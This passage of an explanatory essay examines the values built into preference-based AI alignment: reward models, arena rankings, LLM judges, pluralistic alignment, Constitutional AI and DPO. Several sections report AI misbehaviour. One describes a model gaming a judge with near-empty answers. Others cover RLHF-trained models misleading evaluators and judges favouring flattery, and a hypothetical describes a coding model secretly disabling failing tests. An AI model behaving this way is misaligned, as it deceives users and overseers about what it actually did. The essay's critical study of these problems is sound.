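Smart and colleagues also go beyond their counts and claim that anyone who aligns a model by optimizing preferences must believe, at a minimum, that values are individual, rational, static and reducible to a single quantity. This seems too strong, because a researcher can use a single score for convenience without believing that it captures what people value. The team quotes researchers who say openly that they assume aligning a powerful research model well enough to avoid catastrophe doesn't require first settling hard philosophical questions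 about human values. They may be wrong about that, but the assumption doesn't commit them to thinking that values never change.

### Helpful, honest, harmless

When authors name their target values, they often borrow a list. In the 2021 seed paper, Anthropic's researchers proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Smart and colleagues describe this formula as dominant in their sample. They don't give a count, but they cite five papers that train or test models on Anthropic's dataset of paired answers and another five that name the formula as a guiding principle.

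Ten papers out of 94 are enough to show that the formula has spread, but not how widely. Two of the four seed papers introduced the formula and the dataset, so a sample of papers that cite the seeds was likely to include some that adopted them.

Researchers who reuse the dataset can easily adopt the formula without discussing it. When they train on the data, they inherit its raters' sense of what is harmful and don't need to write their own definition. They also lose part of the original idea, because the dataset covers helpfulness and harmlessness but not honesty.

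Smart and colleagues complain that researchers rarely ask whether such datasets embody the values attached to them. They cite Lindström and others, who argue that researchers often look for the least harmful option without trying to understand what causes the harm. For example, if both answers to a medical question recommend a dangerous dose, the best a rater can do is choose the smaller dose, and the dataset records that dangerous answer as the more harmless one.

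### A review that started elsewhere

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers selected by a different method. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for computer science papers published up to November 2023, then followed up references. A single coder read 85 of the papers in full and only the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of the rest. The coder grouped passages into themes as they came up, without a fixed list of questions, so the review describes patterns and gives few percentages to compare with Smart and colleagues'.

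McKinlay and colleagues reviewed only papers that try to define value alignment, so their review can't confirm that most authors leave values undefined. They found that the definitions in these papers varied and were often shallow, and that authors used values, goals and preferences interchangeably as targets for alignment. This confusion is probably not confined to preference tuning, since the sample didn't start from papers on that technique, although the search terms did cover human preferences as well as value alignment.

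McKinlay and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish values, goals and preferences. Values are general and abstract, goals are what people form when they apply their values to a situation, and preferences are priorities among the options. Someone who values health might set a goal of exercising more, and so prefer walking to work over taking the bus. But she might instead prefer to walk because it is cheaper, and an observer who sees only the choice can't tell which value led to it.

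Most of the papers in this review take their idea of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed a fixed set of basic values that people share across cultures, some of which conflict, such as security and self-direction. McKinlay and colleagues think the theory is popular because the evidence for it is good and its structure is easy to implement in a machine. If they are right about implementation, researchers are choosing an account of values partly because it suits their tools, as we would expect if alignment research inherits the values of machine learning research. But the reviewers don't report asking the researchers why they chose it.

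Smart and colleagues also found Schwartz's theory in their sample. They consider it "ultimately monistic", meaning that it reduces everything to one kind of value, because people resolve conflicts by ranking their values. That doesn't follow, because a person can rank honesty above loyalty without thinking that both are amounts of the same thing. The annotators agreed on whether a paper was monist or pluralist only 54 per cent of the time.

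The two reviews agree about utility functions, which were abundant in the papers McKinlay and colleagues read. Some researchers gave utility several dimensions to keep different values separate, but most looked at only two agents, typically one machine and one human. Work on which values to choose was rarer than work on how a machine could learn a reward, and it was seldom concrete enough to act on.

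### The case against preferences as a stand-in

As Li (2026) puts it in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, many alignment researchers assume that preferences are concrete manifestations of values, so that a machine aligned with preferences is also aligned with values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a wider set of views, which they call preferentist. On these views, people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, and a rational agent maximizes expected utility, the probability-weighted average utility of the possible outcomes. An aligned system then satisfies one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

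To infer preferences from choices, researchers usually assume that people tend to choose the better option but sometimes choose at random. In the most common model, the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(*βU*(*c*)), where *U*(*c*) is its expected utility. With two options, this becomes:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*U*(A) − *U*(B))))

The number *β* represents how reliably people choose what is better for them. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows they choose the better option more consistently. If *β* is 1 and raters pick answer A over answer B 73 per cent of the time, the model implies that A is better by about one unit of utility. But the result would be the same if 73 per cent of raters firmly preferred A and the rest just as firmly preferred B, so a single score fitted to the pooled choices can't distinguish careless mistakes from real disagreement.

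Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when people fall short of the model, they make systematic mistakes, such as misjudging very small probabilities, rather than random ones. However, a better model of these mistakes would not meet the paper's main objection, which is that a preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reason. A rater who prefers a short, blunt answer may value honesty or may just be in a hurry. If the honest answer to the next question is long, a model that learned only the ranking has no good basis for guessing what she would want. On this account, people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a system has to learn those to handle new cases well.

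McKinlay and colleagues describe an experiment that gives this some support. Siebert and colleagues tried to estimate how people rank their own values, using the choices they made and the reasons they gave. Using both gave estimates that were only a little better than using reasons alone, so choices seem to add little once the reasons are known, at least in that setting.

A single score can also represent people's values only if they can always compare their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better, yet not think they are equally good. A utility function cannot represent this, because it must give one option a higher number or give both the same number.

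Choices can also reflect things that aren't values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, observe that a person who puts career before relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. They add that collecting more comparisons doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers first have to decide which ones to collect. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher might ask about keeping promises under pressure, but knowing to ask this already requires an idea of what integrity is.

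These criticisms have reached the mainstream of the field. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal through their choices are not enough for robust alignment. People may be misinformed, want something harmful, or have learned to want only the little they expect to get.

### The case for preferences as a workable proxy

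Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference-based methods that learn a single reward for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or helping with mathematics homework, where people usually know how to weigh the relevant considerations. They also note that raters mostly answer narrow questions, such as how well a reply follows the instructions. They worry about extending this approach to a general assistant that works across many parts of a person's life. A system that optimises its total reward across all tasks would have an incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

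Using preferences also has practical advantages. McKinlay and colleagues note that people find it easier to express preferences than goals. Reward functions are compact, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede, whereas a list of every comparison a person might make would be enormous and give little guidance in new situations. The alternatives are less developed. Edelman and colleagues want richer models that represent why people value things, but they describe this approach as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

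Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, offers a more philosophical defence, which he developed in a 2026 article in *Philosophy & Technology*. He draws on a dispute about whether improving a society requires knowing what a perfectly just one would look like. Non-ideal theorists think it doesn't, because we can see that one arrangement is less unjust than another, adopt it, and then look for the next improvement. Pattison argues that preference tuning works the same way, by comparing answers, reducing evident harms and revising the model repeatedly. On this view, the lack of fixed principles is a strength when people disagree about values and situations are complex.

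The comparative approach is a good answer to the complaint that authors don't define values, because a rater doesn't need a theory of honesty to see that one answer is more misleading than another. But it doesn't determine whose comparisons should count, which most of the papers in Smart and colleagues' sample leave open. It also needs evidence of improvement apart from the preferences themselves, because otherwise a model that learned to flatter its raters would appear to be making moral progress. The economist Amartya Sen, one of the best-known advocates of comparing real alternatives without a theory of perfect justice, also argued against inferring people's welfare from their choices. One can therefore accept the comparative approach and still doubt that preferences are the right thing to compare.

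Developers may already be relying less on preferences alone. According to Edelman and colleagues, researchers have more recently shifted towards writing values down as text, in documents such as the "constitution" that Anthropic uses in training or OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Smart and colleagues' sample ends in 2024, so it may miss much of this shift. But these documents can name a value without defining it, so the model has to work out what it means. Edelman and colleagues warn that an automated moderator guided by such text might ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

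## Performance, from test accuracy to human preference

Researchers who treat preferences as a stand-in for values can report how often people prefer a model's answers as a measure of how well they have aligned it. This gives alignment research its own version of performance, the value that Birhane and colleagues found most often in machine learning papers. The preference rate is calculated much like test accuracy, but people's choices, rather than a test set's labels, determine which answer counts as right.

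### What machine learning papers mean by performance

In the papers that Birhane and colleagues read, performance consistently meant accuracy with every prediction weighted equally, the choice that favoured model X over model Y above. Authors usually took their test data from earlier work to show an improvement over an earlier system. Reusing test data makes results comparable, but it also preserves an earlier decision about which tasks matter. Authors also chose to treat the dataset's label for each example as the single correct answer, which works better for judging whether a photograph shows a cat than whether a comment is rude.

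The papers also used "success", "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for higher accuracy. Birhane and colleagues quote one sentence in which a method "greatly outperforms the current state of the art", with no mention of the test. They point out that researchers could equally have used such words for systems that are safer or that give affected people more of a say.

Language model benchmarks still usually weight every question equally, as Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*. They learned a weight for each of about 21,000 benchmark questions so that the weighted scores would rank models by helpfulness, then tested the weights on large models they had not used to learn them. The unweighted average put pairs of these models in the same order as the helpfulness ranking 54 per cent of the time, barely better than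 chance, while the weighted average did so 78 per cent of the time. The same answers can therefore support quite different rankings depending on the weights, but the experiment doesn't establish which weights are right. The helpfulness ranking came from a reward model, not from people, and with another reward model the gain was smaller (from 48 to 62 per cent).

### Turning comparisons into a score

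Preference tuning starts from comparisons, which have no labels to average. To get a score from them, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. This is the choice model from the discussion of preferences above, with *β* set to 1 and a score *r* for each answer in place of its expected utility:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

A gap of 3 between the scores, for example, gives a probability of 95 per cent.

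A reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to output one number. They show it a prompt with the two answers from a past comparison, turn the gap between its two scores into a probability, and compute a loss:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

They then adjust the model to lower the average loss over all comparisons, which makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the intuition that the predicted win probabilities move until they match the win rates in the data. The raters never supply scores, and only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score would leave every probability unchanged. Because the reward model takes text as input, it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

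The same method can rank whole systems. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. She votes for one answer, calls a tie or says that both are bad, and only then learns which models wrote them (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site fits one Bradley–Terry score per model instead of one per answer, then rescales the scores to make them easier to read. On the scale used in *RSI Arena* (2026), a model with a 100-point lead should win 64 per cent of votes if the two answers are similar in style. A win rate of 70 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 147 points.

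### Seventy raters against thirty

Suppose a hundred people compare two explanations of a medical diagnosis. Answer A is short and answer B is detailed. Seventy people always prefer A and thirty always prefer B. If *p* is the predicted probability that a rater prefers A, the best fit is the *p* that maximizes

70 ln *p* + 30 ln(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 0.7, and the fitted gap in reward is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. A language model that maximizes this reward will give everyone A, because A has the higher score. It wins 70 per cent of comparisons with B, but the thirty people who prefer B never get it.

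The gap would be the same if all hundred people merely wavered, in which case giving everyone A would be fairly harmless. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help tell the two cases apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when raters differ, researchers can't infer the mix of preferences among them from pairwise choices alone and would need rankings of three or more answers.

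When developers train a language model to maximize reward, they usually also penalize it for moving too far from its starting point. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and the penalty has strength *λ*, the best solution gives A rather than B at odds of exp(0.85/*λ*) to 1. With *λ* at 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so almost everyone still gets A. With *λ* at 1, the model gives A 70 per cent of the time, but at random, regardless of who prefers it. Only 58 per cent of people get the answer they prefer, fewer than if everyone got A.

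The thirty do better if something in the prompt identifies them. For example, if a user writes that she is a nurse and wants the details, the reward model can learn to score B higher for prompts like hers. The problem remains when people who want different answers write the same prompt.

Votes also don't measure how much each person cares. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, A is worth 0.6 and B 0.5 to each of the seventy, while A is worth 0 and B 1 to each of the thirty. A wins the vote, but its average value is only 0.42, compared with 0.65 for B. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study this kind of loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical" user, whose preferences best explain everyone's choices but may match nobody's. When the penalty is too weak to matter, tuning moves towards the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons,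 which is the answer the Borda voting rule would pick.

Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case. The ratio is about 1.5 in the example above. They prove that distortion for reinforcement learning from human feedback can reach roughly *β* without the penalty, and can grow exponentially in *β* with it. *β* is higher when people choose more reliably. No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee distortion below about *β*/2, and one existing alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves that. These worst cases come from populations chosen to produce high distortion, so they don't measure how much real users lose. The result without a penalty also applies to Chatbot Arena's top-ranked model, they add, because the site uses the same fit.

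Some developers now skip the separate reward model and tune the model directly on preference comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that this method still lacks a theory of whose preferences count.

### What the two averages share

Average accuracy and a fitted reward both give every data point the same weight, so both can hide a model's consistent failures on a particular group. They also give more influence to people who supply more data. Unless the developer corrects for it, a rater who judges a thousand pairs has a hundred times the influence of one who judges ten.

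Someone can correct a mislabelled photograph in a test set, but a person who prefers a more detailed explanation has not made a mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that preference data are not ground truth as mathematical labels are, because raters judge under time pressure, are influenced by their culture, and may reasonably disagree. Similarly, *Search Arena* (2025), a study of more than 12,000 votes on models that search the web, does not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. When three experts judged a hundred of the same pairs, they agreed with the original voters 68 per cent of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

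So the standard is the raters' judgment, which can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people now judge chatbot answers more strictly than they used to. A model's win rate would hardly change if people became equally strict about both answers. It would fall if the model stayed the same while its rivals improved, whereas accuracy on a fixed test would not.

This difference seems to make preference tuning less open to one of Birhane and colleagues' complaints, since nobody has to pretend that a single true label exists. In practice, developers can end up pretending this again when they check a reward model's accuracy, because the model scores lower if its choice matches that of the thirty.

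### What wins a comparison

If raters are the standard, it matters what they respond to. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined about 137,000 votes on 116 models from a French arena and found that bold type and varied vocabulary were the two features most consistently associated with winning. This is only a correlation. A model that formats its answers well may also reason well, and readers may find formatted answers easier to use.

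Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use a language model to choose the winner. Its preferences are easier to test, because researchers can change the style of an answer while keeping the content the same. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with five models from 2024 and 2025. In some pairs, the two answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown (simple markup for headings, lists and bold type). In other pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. A judge with no bias would call each pair a tie. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

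| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

A judge that scores +0.68 and never calls a tie picks markdown 84 per cent of the time. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs picked markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the five models picked it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Sixty human judgements leave a margin of error of at least 12 points either way, so the gap is convincing for the most biased judges but not for the one at 73 per cent. The results on length are mixed, and the paper's figures contradict one of its summary claims, that every model prefers concise answers. All five judges usually preferred a complete answer to one cut short.

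Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared machine and human preferences more directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. They then tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges, and collected three human judgements on each of a hundred answer pairs per feature. The models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. The language models picked the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people picked it in about half.

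Lists were the exception. Reward models strongly favoured them but disagreed with people in only about 15 per cent of cases, because people mostly favoured them too. This fits poorly with Soumik's finding that people hardly care about markdown. Whether formatting is a bias or a real advantage probably depends on the question, and counting every preference for a tidy answer as an error would be a mistake.

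Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, the human raters in that data had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. A reward model can pick up a mild tendency like this and apply it far more often than people would. Training on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer is marked as worse reduced the disagreement with people only from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

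Some recent results are more reassuring. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and measured a bias towards longer answers of less than 0.011 in all of them. But the highest value, from the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini, was only 0.010, which suggests that the difference from earlier studies is due more to the audit's method than to improvement in the judges. The audit gives better evidence of improvement on difficult questions that have a right answer. The judges' agreement with that answer, corrected for chance, was 0.309 for GPT-4o, 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6.

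Model judges still do badly on some tasks without a clear right answer. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), four general-purpose models rated research ideas written in different styles. The style noticeably affected their feasibility ratings, even though it doesn't change how easy an idea is to carry out.

Judges have also rewarded answers with no substance. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that a training run collapsed when the model being trained learned to produce a few stock words and no solution, and the judge kept marking these answers as correct. The judge was checking answers against a reference solution, which should be easier than choosing a winner. Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten near-empty responses. On a set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66 per cent of the time on average, GPT-4o 10 per cent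 and Claude 4 less than 1 per cent. The researchers nearly eliminated the problem in their own judges by training them on examples of empty answers.

Two results from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because the judges were much weaker than current ones. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), researchers crafted one fixed response, irrelevant to every question, that achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues found that changing one important fact in each of a strong model's answers lowered its score by 13 per cent, while making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96 per cent. They also found that a judge's rating for style predicted its overall rating almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence, because the same judge gave both ratings and its ratings for correctness also predicted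 the overall rating quite well.

### When people prefer a more capable model

Even if people and judges chose perfectly and always for good reasons, there would still be a question about what their choices measure. If a company releases a model that is better at programming, and users prefer it because their programs now work, it is unclear whether the company has made its model more aligned.

There is a good case that a more capable model that people prefer has also become better aligned. Alignment research aims to make a system do what people intend, and someone who asks for a working program intends to get one. If the old model failed, she has no reason to care whether it misunderstood her or lacked the skill. Alignment researchers have also long worried about misunderstanding, because a system that carries out a request literally can do something its user never wanted. A more capable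 model is often better at working out what she meant. On this view, a preference for the more useful model is the evidence that researchers should look for.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) list the opposing argument among intuitive arguments on both sides that they consider unreliable without measurements. According to this argument, people prefer smarter models, so if aligning a model means satisfying preferences, almost any gain in ability counts as alignment, and alignment is no longer a distinct goal. They do find that scores on two preference benchmarks rise with general ability.

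Raters can also prefer an answer because it persuades them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), preference tuning raised human approval without necessarily making answers more correct. On one question-answering task, evaluators misjudged 42.9 per cent of answers before tuning and 58.5 per cent after. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that models were better at recognizing unethical actions after tuning but less accurate on a test of truthfulness. Most of that loss came from an earlier stage, in which models imitate sample answers. Both experiments used models that are now old, but they show that approval can rise while honesty falls.

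A hypothetical case shows how the two views differ. An old model completes 60 of 100 programming tasks and a new one completes 80. In five of the 100 tasks, each model secretly disables a failing test, which users have told it not to do. Most users will prefer the new model, and it does more of what they asked for. But it breaks a clear instruction just as often as the old one, and if nobody notices the disabled tests, users' votes will not reflect this.

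The case for "yes" is right that usefulness is part of the aim, at least when the old model failed because it misunderstood people. But it does not justify treating a higher win rate as alignment progress in general, because the win rate doesn't show why the old model lost. Researchers can investigate that separately by comparing the two models on tasks both can do and counting how often each departs from its instructions.

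## Generalization, efficiency and novelty in alignment methods

A comparison like that covers only the tasks the researchers chose. A model that disables no failing tests in a hundred familiar tasks might still disable one in a programming language it has rarely seen. Researchers therefore also need to know how far its good behaviour extends to unfamiliar tasks, which they call generalization. Among the values the 2022 study found in machine learning papers, only performance was more common.

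Birhane and colleagues found that researchers usually claim generalization when a method performs well on several datasets or tasks. These researchers rarely explain why they picked those datasets or why the results should hold elsewhere. A method that works on film, restaurant and product reviews may still fail on medical notes.

Birhane and colleagues also object to the assumption that new cases will resemble past ones, or that a model should treat them alike. If a company trained a hiring model on past decisions that favoured men, the model would generalize well in the usual sense by continuing to favour men.

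Some alignment researchers use "generalize" in much the same way. In the abstract of *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) report that the benefits of simple techniques "generalize to a variety of alignment evaluations". This claim has the same form as those in the 2022 study, with alignment tests in place of ordinary datasets, but one example tells us little about the field.

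Generalization can mean two things in alignment research. A developer may want one set of values to suit all users, or may want a model's good behaviour to persist in situations its training didn't cover. A hospital's assistant might achieve only the second goal, by reliably following the hospital's rules in cases nobody foresaw, even though those rules would suit hardly anyone else. The complaint about using one model for every setting applies mainly to the first goal.

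### Good behaviour in new situations

An agent trained to collect a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of a game level may learn to run to the right instead, and nobody will notice until someone moves the coin. In the new levels, the agent still jumps over obstacles competently, but it runs past the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent's skills carry over to new situations but the intended goal does not.

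A related problem arises when a model becomes more capable than the people supervising it. Researchers who study weak-to-strong generalization train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which stands in for the human supervisors. They test whether the strong model does the task as intended or copies the weaker model's mistakes.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that researchers in most of AI demonstrate what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to demonstrate what it won't do, including in conditions they haven't tested. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) points out that a more general model has to stay aligned in more situations, many of them unlike those it was trained on.

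Alignment researchers would therefore have reason to value this kind of generalization even if nobody else in machine learning did, but they might still have inherited a weak way of testing for it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie looked for worst-case or adversarial results. He found them in all four papers on robustness or red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), but in none of the four on reinforcement learning from human feedback or the two on interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings).

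Navaie coded the ten papers alone, and ten are too few to describe a field. The pattern is still plausible, because researchers who propose a tuning method usually report average results. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the tuning method of that name, does at least list generalization beyond the training data as an open question.

### One set of values for all users

In the earlier medical example, seventy people preferred a short explanation and thirty a detailed one, and tuning on their pooled choices gave everyone the short one. LaCroix explains that adding more people makes it harder to satisfy everyone, because the group shares fewer preferences as it grows, until only abstract ideals such as fairness remain, and these are too vague to train on. He contrasts general assistants with AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, a narrow target, and directly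 affects fewer people.

He also thinks that developers have commercial reasons to smooth over disagreement, since a product that responds consistently is easier to scale and use. The usual training methods may also smooth it over. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites findings that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's outputs much less varied, and that this follows from the usual training setup. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns against aligning models to a "Silicon Valley default" set of preferences.

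Pluralistic alignment is an attempt to do better by treating disagreement among people as something a model should represent. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses an earlier division of this work into three goals and illustrates them with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets.

- Overton pluralism means covering the range of views that people actually hold or find defensible, such as expanding the scheme, expanding it with exemptions, or leaving streets as they are.
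- Steerable pluralism means following a perspective that someone specifies, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population would. If half the residents want a broad expansion, the model should give that answer half the time.

These goals lead to different results for the medical explanation. An Overton approach might mention that both a short and a detailed explanation are available. A steerable model would let each person ask for the kind they want. A model that matched the population would give the short answer to a random 70 per cent of people, so only 58 per cent would get the answer they prefer, as calculated earlier. Matching a population is useful for predicting survey results but can be a poor way to answer an individual. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point more generally.

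Of 70 collected works on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring topics, 29 specify both a pluralistic goal and a real group of people to compare the model with. Some have more than one goal or group, so there are 38 combinations, of which 18 are distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. The collection shows that a fair number of alignment researchers reject a single set of values for everyone, though it doesn't cover the whole field.

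It is harder to establish whether their methods represent people faithfully. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 80 per cent of one but only 20 per cent of the other favour a proposal. A model that swaps the two groups' figures will still correctly predict 50 per cent support overall. Some researchers also use invented people. One dataset for studying pluralism simulates 1,500 users, and Wu and Bodhwani caution that a plausible invented persona is not equivalent to a survey respondent.

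Smart and colleagues object that even recent pluralistic work keeps the economic framework they criticize, in which people have preferences and a system tries to satisfy them. The objection fits methods that replace one reward function with several, but it applies less well to Overton pluralism, because a model can set out the views people hold on a question without trying to maximize anyone's satisfaction.

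A different objection is that a model may represent many views across a population and still tell each user what she wants to hear. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) therefore argues that combining preferences fairly is necessary but not enough. With such a model, a user who already opposes car-free streets might never see an argument for them.

A single standard is also sometimes the right aim. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) points out that some decisions, such as a shared safety policy, can't preserve every disagreement indefinitely. If a developer lets each community decide whether a model may help make a dangerous pathogen, the most permissive community sets the risk for everyone. So when alignment researchers apply one rule to all users, they may have inherited the habit from machine learning, but the problem may also require it. The claim that they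 inherited it is more convincing for matters of taste, culture and contested politics, where one person's answer does little to endanger anyone else.

### Efficiency and the ability to scale up

Efficiency appears in 84 per cent of the papers in the 2022 study, but authors value low resource use in only 15 per cent of those, or about 13 papers. More often, they want to build larger systems. In one typical sentence, the authors praise a system for making good use of a single machine and also scaling to thousands.

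Birhane and colleagues compare this to Jevons's paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. If a new method halves the cost of training, a rich laboratory may train a model twice as large instead of saving the money.

Human judgement is often the scarce resource in alignment research, because preference tuning typically requires tens of thousands of comparisons. Researchers have responded by replacing many human raters with language models.

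### From human raters to machine feedback

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without any human labels of harm. They began with a model tuned only to be helpful and gave it requests meant to draw out harmful answers. They then had the model criticize and rewrite each answer according to a written principle, for example by pointing out anything dangerous or illegal. They repeated this process and trained the model on the final versions.

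In the next stage, the model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a model judged which better satisfied a principle. The team used these judgements, along with human judgements of helpfulness, for ordinary preference tuning with a reward model. About ten short principles replaced the human labels of harm.

The team had other reasons besides saving labour. They expected AI systems to surpass people at more and more tasks, so human supervisors would eventually need help. Their earlier assistant had also become evasive because raters rewarded it for dodging harmful questions. Ten principles are also short enough for anyone to read and dispute, whereas nobody can work out what tens of thousands of labels add up to by reading them.

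Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to ones trained on human labels of harm. But Bai and colleagues had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favoured a method designed to reduce evasion. The team acknowledges that automating more of the supervision could obscure how decisions are made. They also acknowledge that they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and they think a wider group of people should revise them.

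Direct preference optimization still needs comparisons, from people or machines, but it saves developers the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains how this works. When developers maximize reward under the penalty *λ* described earlier, a formula gives the best solution. The tuned model's probability for an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/*λ*), where *r* is the reward. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in reward between two answers:

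*r*_A − *r*_B = *λ* [ln(*π*(A)/*π*₀(A)) − ln(*π*(B)/*π*₀(B))]

Here *π*₀ is the starting model's probability for an answer and *π* is the tuned model's. The tuned model's probabilities therefore imply a difference in reward between two answers. Developers can put that difference directly into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the model until its predictions fit the comparisons.

In the medical example, the starting model gives the two answers equally often. If the tuned model gives the short answer about 4,800 times as often as the detailed one, and *λ* is 0.1, the implied reward difference is 0.1 × ln 4,800, or about 0.85. This difference predicts that 70 per cent of raters will prefer the short answer. The prediction is correct, so training stops there. Developers get the same result as before with less work.

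Later researchers have tried to make alignment methods even more efficient. Three method papers from 2025 and 2026 show how some of them describe the gains and drawbacks, though these papers may not be representative.

- *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) describes good human data as often scarce or costly. It also warns that machine-made preferences can be no better aligned than the models that produce them.
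- *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) presents machine feedback as the cheaper alternative to human feedback, but then finds machine feedback expensive too, because a large model has to write and judge the answers. It proposes generating new comparisons as strings of numbers inside a model, with little need for either people or language models to judge anything.
- *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) suggests that relying less on human annotation could give more people access to preference tuning. It also acknowledges that the method may amplify biases in its prompts, annotators or judges.

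None of the papers in the 2022 study presented evidence that efficiency helps groups with few resources. *ActiveUltraFeedback* says only that it could "potentially" widen access for such groups, which isn't evidence either.

Smart and colleagues call the broader trend "alignment without humans". Some of the researchers they reviewed consider people too expensive, too slow or too unreliable as a source of information about their own preferences, and some use no human input to decide what a model should be aligned with. The second group is the most open to criticism, because if no person has any say in the criteria, it is hard to see why meeting them should count as alignment with human values. A machine judge that applies principles written by people is still following their instructions in a limited way.

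### What the same money buys

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) measured what developers gain by switching from human to machine feedback. Earlier comparisons usually used the same number of examples of each, but this study spent the same budget on each. It used the data to tune three open models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

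| | Human comparisons | Machine comparisons, helpfulness | Machine comparisons, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated price of each | $1.30 | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| Number for $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |

At every budget tested for both sources, up to $1,000, machine data did at least as well as human data. Most of the gain came from the first few hundred dollars, and then results levelled off or declined. On helpfulness, human data beat the best machine result for two of the three models, but only with $13,000 spent on it. On summarization, human data never matched the best machine result. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reached a win rate of 72 per cent with machine data and 59 per cent with human data.

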